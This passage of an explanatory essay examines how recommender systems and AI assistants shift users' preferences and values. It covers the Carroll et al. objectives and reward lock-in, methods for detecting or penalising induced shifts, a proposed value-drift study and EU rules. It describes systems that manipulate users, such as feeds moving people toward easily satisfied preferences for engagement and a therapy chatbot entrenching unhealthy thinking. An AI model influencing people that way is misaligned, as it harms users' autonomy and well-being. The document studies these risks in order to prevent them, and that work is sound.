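On this account, a system does wrong if it changes someone's values against her wishes or keeps her from a change she wants. Daniel wanted to appreciate jazz, so the friend who changed his taste helped him. Bob originally preferred never to see conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, so showing them to him would be wrong. The account also improves on a purely causal test. That test would object to a recommender that made Ashton or Franklin like mushrooms, because the recommender caused the change, although the mushroom-hater would be grateful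 for it.

It is less helpful in Finley's case, because most people have no wishes about most of the tastes they might acquire, and those are largely the tastes a feed changes. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something that would change the user, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. That assumes the system can predict the change. They also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them, so that a user could say, for example, that her apparent fondness for 1970s musicals was an anomaly.

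The harder problem is that a system could also change a person's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They note that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. Suppose that for the first month, Bob's feed shows him videos that praise people who question everything, and he starts to wish he were less trusting. When the feed then shows him conspiracy theories, they change his preferences in a way he now wants, so the change passes the test.

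There are three possible responses, and each has a cost:

- One can go by the meta-preferences that Bob had before the feed reached him. This catches the trick, but it would also prevent him from ever revising his ideals with a system's help.
- One can ask what Bob wants his meta-preferences to be. Ashton and Franklin allow for any number of higher levels, but the feed could work on each of those too.
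- One can ask how the meta-preferences changed, which brings back Ammann's criterion with all its difficulties.

The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues summarise, argues that most changes affect ordinary preferences. We can still judge these changes by a person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, as long as those have not changed too. If Bob watches conspiracy videos every night and wishes that he didn't, that wish is useful evidence that the influence on him is objectionable. Bob most needs protection when the influence is thorough enough to change his meta-preferences as well, but they are then no longer useful evidence.

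### Approval before, after or both

A simpler test is to ask people whether they approve. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, which steers people towards an option without forbidding the others, should make people better off as judged by themselves. This test does not specify whether people should judge by the values they held before the nudge or those they hold after it. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because her values have changed. L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem, and Pettigrew (2023) discusses it in *Nudging for changing selves*.

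According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and alters her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can do both. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that people cannot fully anticipate these changes, which limits their ability to make informed and authentic plans.

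This weakens the earlier self's authority. Before Daniel loved jazz, he did not know what loving it would be like, so if he had said it wasn't worth the trouble, he would have been guessing. But someone could defend Bob's feed with the same argument, since nobody knows what it is like to see through the official story until he believes he has. So a lack of first-hand experience can't by itself be a reason to ignore someone's refusal.

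Later approval is unreliable for another reason. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that this test may have no single answer for transformative decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they had chosen. Finley loves jazz now, but might have been just as happy with gardening if the recommender had promoted that.

Paul suggests focusing on discovery rather than outcome when making such choices. According to Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living authentically partly means finding out what it is like to choose and to live with the resulting preferences, even if one ends up worse off. This fits Daniel, who made a choice, but offers little to Bob, who was changed by the feed's selections rather than by a choice of his own.

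The opposite disagreement is also possible, where the earlier self wants a life that the later self hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then hate the life. The table also includes this reluctant poet and Diana, the tired woman whose AI personal trainer nudges her off the couch.

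| Person | Change | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Loves jazz, through a friend | Wants to try | Approves |
| Finley | Loves jazz, through a feed | No view | Approves |
| Bob | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Objects | Approves |
| Poet | Becomes a poet | Approves | Objects |
| Diana | Takes up exercise | Objects | Approves |

If we rely only on the later self's judgment, we have to approve of what happened to Bob, and if we rely only on the earlier self's, the poet ends up miserable. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes a stronger condition, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This works better than relying on either self alone, because it accepts Daniel's change and rejects Bob's and the poet's. But it also rules out nudging Diana off the couch, though many people would think that a good friend should get her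 moving.

Requiring approval from a person's selves before and after a change can also be too permissive if the change comes in small steps. Suppose Bob's belief in conspiracies is rated from 0 to 10, and at any point on the scale he is content to move up by one, both before and after the step. He can then go from 0 to 10 with both selves approving each step, although at 0 he would have been horrified by 10. The condition has to apply to the whole change, so someone has to know in advance where the steps are leading.

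### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues restate the disagreement in their formal model, in which the system's actions can change the person who evaluates those actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that the system could bring about. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self would want the system to always do nothing, while his altered self would want it to always show him conspiracy theories. In such situations, designers must decide which version's standards count, and they do so by choosing the system's objective, whether they realise it or not.

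The decision can't be based on the mathematics alone. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so a system whose objective uses only those numbers can't nudge her and leave him alone.

A critic can reply that the model is just missing some facts. For instance, it does not record whether deception produced a version of the person, and it represents meta-preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact about every situation. A feed might affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics in a single evening, and different facts would matter for each.

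### The eight objectives

They compare eight objectives, most of which resemble something that researchers have already used or proposed.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes that lead to higher scores later | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Producing an end-state that approves of everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
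| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever the original preferences favour, including keeping or restoring them | Can lock people in or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions of the person that would have arisen without the system | Whatever those versions favour | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course, and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | None: the person must develop as she would have without the system | Often permits nothing but inaction |
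| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once | Allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the right judge | Whatever that version favours | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the system could bring about | Only changes that leave no version worse off than inaction would | Often permits nothing but inaction |

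The privileged version of a person can be hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues mention an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Both have some appeal in Bob's case, since a better-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories. But a designer would have to guess what an ideally informed Bob would say, because nobody can ask him.

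The objectives lead to the following policies in three of the cases. We assume that Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, that Diana is initially tired, and that the system plans more than two steps ahead except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Influence | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Influence | Influence | Influence until the last step |
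| Initial reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

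The entries for Bob and Diana necessarily match in every row. Apart from privileged reward, only the constrained objective and ParetoUD spare both Bob and the poet, because they never influence anyone in these examples.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, first tests policies for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. They describe this test as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition. From the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

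Bob's numbers show how strict the test is. By his original scores (−100 for a step with conspiracy theories, +10 for one without), ten steps of inaction total 100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at k of the ten steps, the original Bob's total is

−100k + 10 × (10 − k) = 100 − 110k

which is below 100 unless k is zero. Even one showing fails the test, however much the altered Bob would enjoy it. The same sum keeps Diana on the couch. If the trainer could find a gentler nudge that tired Diana rated at 12, slightly above the 10 she gives to being left alone, and energetic Diana still liked it, the test would allow it. So ParetoUD permits influence that everyone involved can accept from the start, and for many kinds of help such influence may exist.

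Oddly, the test also gives a veto to every version of the person that the system could produce, including those it could produce only by manipulation. If a powerful system could turn Bob into a fanatic who hated all ordinary news, the fanatic's ratings could stop the system from showing the real Bob a news story he would like, even if Bob never became a fanatic.

### Reward lock-in

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can give a system an incentive to stop those preferences from changing. The method works for Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because the system then has no incentive to make him like them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, the best policy under this objective is to influence him back, whatever he wants by then. Carroll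 and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society, but they apply it to one person whom a system unnaturally keeps in an earlier state of mind.

A more realistic case is a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, responds well to at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developers train it to maximise long-term reward based on those responses, it may encourage these patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself. Retraining the chatbot every few months might not solve this, because if it has already entrenched Charlie's preferences, he will express the same ones again.

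A system that optimizes for initial reward, judging outcomes by a person's original preferences, can still change those preferences. The poet originally wants to write poetry, so the system pushes him to do it. This changes his preferences, and he comes to hate writing poetry. The system keeps encouraging him anyway because it considers only his original preferences.

Lock-in is objectionable by Ammann's standard because it blocks legitimate change. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, which is that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds. An assistant that held Owen to the priorities he had before his child was born would do this kind of harm.

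But people sometimes want their earlier preferences to bind them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is following an earlier self against a later one, as in lock-in. The difference seems to be that Alice asked it to. Ashton and Franklin could add that she presumably still wants to want healthy food, even while she craves fast food. If she had thought it over for a month and decided that the rule was making her unhappy, both considerations would favour letting her order the fast food.

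### Helping without a theory of the best help

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers can restrict a system to help that is unambiguously good, in which case it will often do nothing, or they can decide which influence is acceptable, a difficult judgement that they will sometimes get wrong. Better knowledge of users would not remove this choice, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the system knows exactly what every version of the person wants.

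They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. People help one another in generally acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves, so it may be possible to build assistants that do the same. They compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, where impossibility results have not stopped societies from making collective decisions.

The comparison with human helpers is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that systems must wait for a complete theory, but it is less reassuring about systems that already exist. Daniel's friend could see whether he was enjoying himself, and would probably have stopped inviting him if he had kept falling asleep. She was also only one of several people who influenced him. A large platform influences millions of people in pursuit of a single objective, usually sees only what they click on, and earns money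 from their attention. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' interests, but their analysis assumes designers who care only about users' welfare.

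## Ways to detect and limit unwanted change

A company that wanted to avoid changing its users in objectionable ways would need to know how its recommender affects them, preferably before releasing it. It could then train the recommender differently, rank by something other than engagement, or limit how far people's preferences may move. Researchers have proposed methods for all of these, but have tested them only in simulations or single sessions, if at all. Every method also requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable.

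### Predicting shifts before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe how to forecast the effect of a new recommender from records of how people responded to earlier ones. The method needs logs of the lists each user saw and the item she picked from each list. It also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Here the assumption is that a user is more likely to pick an item the more she likes it, with some randomness. The forecast has four steps:

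1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her current preferences. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the log.
2. The new recommender, which no real user has seen, offers a list to a simulated copy of the user.
3. The network predicts her pick, adds it to her history and estimates her preferences again.
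4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 many times shows where the new recommender would probably take her.

To judge whether a forecast shift is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be particularly harmful. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, the change that would occur if she saw random recommendations. They measure the distance from a safe shift by how much less she would have liked the recommended items if her preferences had followed it. Suppose the video app turns the viewer into someone who rates workout videos at 0.9, when random videos would have left her at 0.3. Ten workout videos are worth 9 to her now but would have been worth 3 under the natural shift, so the distance is 6.

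The same comparison can guide training if the recommender's reward is the sum of three scores for each item, based on the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural ones. Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. These users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could increase its reward by shifting them toward those preferences.

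| Score based on | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with the safe-shift scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the safe-shift scores, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easy to satisfy. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. Adding the scores kept users much closer to those preferences. The numbers in the last column are high partly because the recommender trained on the same measures that the researchers used to judge it.

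The loss of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, is 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon recommender and 8% compared with the short-sighted one. Two months of improvements at Netflix raised viewing by 0.37%, so few companies would voluntarily give up 8% of engagement.

The researchers used the true rule by which simulated users change to produce the results in the table. When they used the trained network instead, both recommenders with the safe-shift scores still ranked above both without them. But the network overestimated the totals for the harmful recommenders, giving one 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A company could therefore use such a forecast to choose between recommenders, but should not rely on it to estimate how much harm the chosen one will do.

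The weakest part of the method is its use of random recommendations as the standard for natural change. Ashton and Franklin call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but the execution lacking. Random recommendations also influence people, because they reflect whatever the catalogue has most of. If two-thirds of an app's videos were about fitness, becoming a fitness enthusiast would count as a natural change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Carroll and colleagues chose them only as a stand-in for an ideal in which a person could see everything on offer and direct her own development.

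Another difficulty with real users is that the network can tell a taste the app created from one it discovered only if the choice model is right. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, which would give a company some warning. They acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever drives behaviour at the moment, so the method might detect a new taste for workouts but is not designed to detect a change in values.

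### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that leaves the user's preferences free to change but stops the system from gaining reward through the change.

A diagram can show how a video app's choice of video affects its reward, completed views. One route of arrows runs from the choice through the viewer's preferences to the reward, and another runs through her loyalty to the app. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in such a diagram, a system can have an incentive to control something only if a route of arrows runs from the system's choice through that thing to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete the arrow from the choice to her preferences when they calculate the reward. The app can still gain by earning her loyalty with good recommendations,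 which they consider fair.

With a path-specific objective, the system scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under some default action. In the earlier example, ten clips about discipline followed by 90 training videos brought 55 completed views, compared with 30 for recipes alone, because the clips made the viewer devoted to training. If she would finish only 20% of training videos with her original preferences, the clips would still count for 1 view but the training videos for only 18. The plan would then score 19, less than the 30 for recipes, so the system would not choose it.

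To set the default, designers can simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender they trust, apply a rule for how such preferences usually change, or treat current preferences as fixed. The last option is the simplest, but it works only if people would have changed little anyway.

A system with a path-specific objective still responds to changes that have other causes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, if the viewer took up training on a doctor's advice, the app would start to recommend more workouts.

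The researchers also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which selection between competing programs had increased the shift in users' interests. All three defaults reduced the shift without noticeably lowering accuracy. An earlier remedy, which moved the programs between different groups of users at every step, worked less well. It slowed both learning and the shift at first, but eventually made the programs more accurate and the shift larger.

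Interests still drifted under every method, and even under random recommendations, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if what is being protected is "stable", meaning that influence without any aim is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because a feed that only ranked posts by predicted engagement moved some opinions to the right.

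The method also needs more knowledge than companies usually have. Over several steps, no experiment alone can reveal what a person's preferences would have been under the default, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also correct every stage that rewards engagement. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues corrected the score that decided which programs survived. If a company corrected its recommender's training but still used A/B tests to choose between versions by how many users came back, those tests could restore the incentive.

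Ashton and Franklin's point about meta-preferences also applies here. A system that gets no reward for changing people would not deliberately help someone who wants to acquire a new taste.

### Ranking by the values people state

A platform could also rank posts by values that users choose instead of by engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had a language model score each post on X from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values. Users weight each value between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum. If a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post about a neighbour's kindness that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. A trainer's boast that scores 1 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 1 − 3 = −2, so it appears near the bottom of the user's feed.

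Their experiments tested whether people could recognise the result. In the first, 141 people filled in a 57-item values questionnaire. They then compared X's version of their own feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition ranged from about 90% for caring to 47% for not upsetting other people.

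In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. Offering all nineteen sliders would give people more control over their feeds but make it harder for them to check that the sliders worked.

People's slider settings matched their own values only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. Some people may have chosen values they wished they held, and others whatever suited their mood. The system also had only a few hundred posts to reorder, all already selected by X's algorithm, so it could not promote a value that none of those posts expressed.

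Each person used the system in a single session, so the experiments cannot show how such a feed would affect anyone's values over time. It might keep people's values as they are. A user who lowers the setting for achievement at a stressful time would see fewer posts that might later revive her ambition, much as Owen's assistant kept him close to his old priorities. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that people might see only posts that reinforce their views. They suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual prevalence in other people's feeds, or adding posts that express opposing values but appeal to people on both sides. They also want users to be able to revise their settings, but a user has to notice that her values have changed before she thinks of doing so.

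Software that lets users control their feeds through these weights could also let a platform or government steer users toward particular values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this risk too.

### Setting limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should monitor how those preferences develop and keep the influence within limits. Under their proposal, "Constructive Alignment", a system tries to improve a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

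- It should not create lasting conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that her preferences depend on.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her future options open.

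Together, these constraints can distinguish cases that the eight objectives for changing preferences could not. Bob would endorse his new life as a conspiracy theorist, but his feed increased his factual errors, so it violates the fourth constraint. The trainer who gets Diana off the couch doesn't mislead her, and she approves afterwards. Someone still has to decide what counts as a factual error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited.

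To apply the constraint on influence, the system measures the gap at each step between a person's expected preferences and those she would have had under the baseline. The sum of these gaps must stay below a limit. If the viewer's gap is 0.1 after one month, 0.2 after two, 0.3 after three and 0.4 after four, the sum is 1. A gap of 0.1 that appears at once and lasts ten months gives the same sum.

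The details need more work. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, which they describe as a limit on speed. But their formula caps the size of the gap at each step, so a system could reach the cap in a single step. The formula also compares averages over all possible outcomes, so a feed that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could show no gap.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and report no experiment. They leave open most of the decisions that determine what the system would do: how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and distance, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and accept that a baseline of no intervention does not suit addiction or discrimination, where a person's existing path is already harmful.

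Monitoring would also require a company to infer people's values continuously from what they do and write. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoid this by letting users state their values, but this approach misses changes that users don't notice. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a shop's search box would need far less monitoring than an assistant that someone consults every day.

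### A study that could detect value drift

All these methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew whether recommenders cause value drift at all. A study of the video app could find out by following this schedule:

| Time | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Start | Complete the 57-item values questionnaire twice, two weeks apart |
| Months 1 to 6 | Use the app as usual, use it with the same varied selection for everyone, or stay off it, by random assignment |
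| End of month 6 | Complete the questionnaire |
| Months 7 to 9 | All stay off the app |
| End of month 9 | Complete the questionnaire |
| Months 10 to 18 | All may use the app again, with the varied selection |
| End of month 18 | Complete the questionnaire |

The two surveys at the start measure how much answers vary by chance. The group with the varied selection isolates the effect of personalised recommendations, and the group that stays off the app shows the effect of using it at all. A difference between groups that lasts from month 6 to month 18 would be good evidence of value drift. Before people returned to the app, the researchers would need to restore each person's original list of followed accounts, because on X the algorithm's effect seems to have persisted through such lists.

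The study would recruit separate groups of teenagers, people in their twenties and people in their forties, and randomise within each. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in one value chosen in advance, it would need about 1,570 people per condition in each age group without initial scores. Adjusting for initial scores would lower this to about 800 for adults, if their initial and later scores correlate at .7, and to about 1,180 for teenagers, whose correlation might be .5. The whole study would need roughly 8,300 people, plus extra to allow for dropout, which is more than the X experiment had but far fewer than Facebook's. Showing that the effect on teenagers differs from the effect on adults by 0.1 would require about twice as many people in each condition.

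Opposite changes in different people can cancel out in an average, so the researchers should also check whether each person's ranking of priorities changed more with the usual app than with the varied selection. They could use a language model to label the values in the videos each person saw, then test whether that person's own values moved towards those. To test how broad the changes are, they could give participants choices about work, money and family, and ask a friend who doesn't know which condition the participant was in to describe the participant's priorities.

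Asking people about their values may itself change them. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that the way people are asked about their preferences helps form those preferences. Some participants should therefore answer only the last questionnaire, so that researchers can see whether repeated questioning affected the others' answers.

Even this study would miss some effects. Participants shown the varied selection would still have friends who use the ordinary app, and many adults would already have used it for years. Teenagers opening their first account would be the most informative group. The questionnaire would also miss value capture that leaves people's stated priorities unchanged.

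### What EU law requires

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on recommenders. Its Digital Services Act has applied to most platforms since February 2024, except those run by micro and small firms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026). In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two more laws, which the European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve.

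| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and make any choice of feed easy to reach |
| Article 28 | In force | Platforms open to minors must protect their privacy, safety and security |
| Articles 34 and 35 | In force for very large platforms | They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental well-being |
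| Article 38 | In force for very large platforms | They must offer at least one feed that does not use profiling |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Age limits and safer design for minors |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | A ban on manipulative interfaces, and controls on addictive features |

Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as her interests. The duty to offer a feed without profiling has led to disputes about how easily people can find that feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram made this option hard to find and to save permanently, and an Amsterdam court ruled on the complaint in October 2025. The DSA Observatory (2026) reports that Meta appealed but changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, has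 made a similar complaint about YouTube.

If the results of the X experiment apply more widely, making it easier to switch to a feed without profiling may do little for people whom a feed has already changed. The right to such a feed therefore probably protects new users more than long-standing ones.

Platforms' duties towards minors are broader but less precise. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that non-binding guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to show minors less harmful content and switching off features that encourage excessive use. The proposed KIDS Act would turn some of these guidelines into law and extend them to games, AI companions and general chatbots. Children under 13 could not have their own accounts on social media or video platforms, those aged 13 and 14 would need a restricted account run by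 a parent, and teenagers could open their own from 15. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, notes that recommendations based on profiling are among the features that would bring a service under the age limit. He adds that the proposal regulates almost only the design of services, not their content.

None of these rules treats a change in someone's values as a harm in itself. The closest are the rules on well-being and manipulation. In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that its design, including its personalised recommender, could do. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the concern was compulsive use and reduced self-control, so the finding was mainly about habits rather than values.

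The Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their "economic behaviour", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That wording applies more clearly to a trick that gets someone to subscribe than to a feed that slowly makes her care more about status. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would also let users turn off addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The objection is especially strong for changes in values, since people who don't notice a change have no reason to turn the features off.

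Existing law could help detect value drift. Very large platforms must give researchers access to data, as EU Law Analysis (2025) notes, and a regulator could argue that the platforms' risk assessments should cover lasting changes in minors' values. If the KIDS Act passes in its present form, it might create a natural experiment. Researchers could compare teenagers who have just turned 15 with slightly younger ones who still have restricted accounts, although an age gap of a few months would reveal only quick effects.
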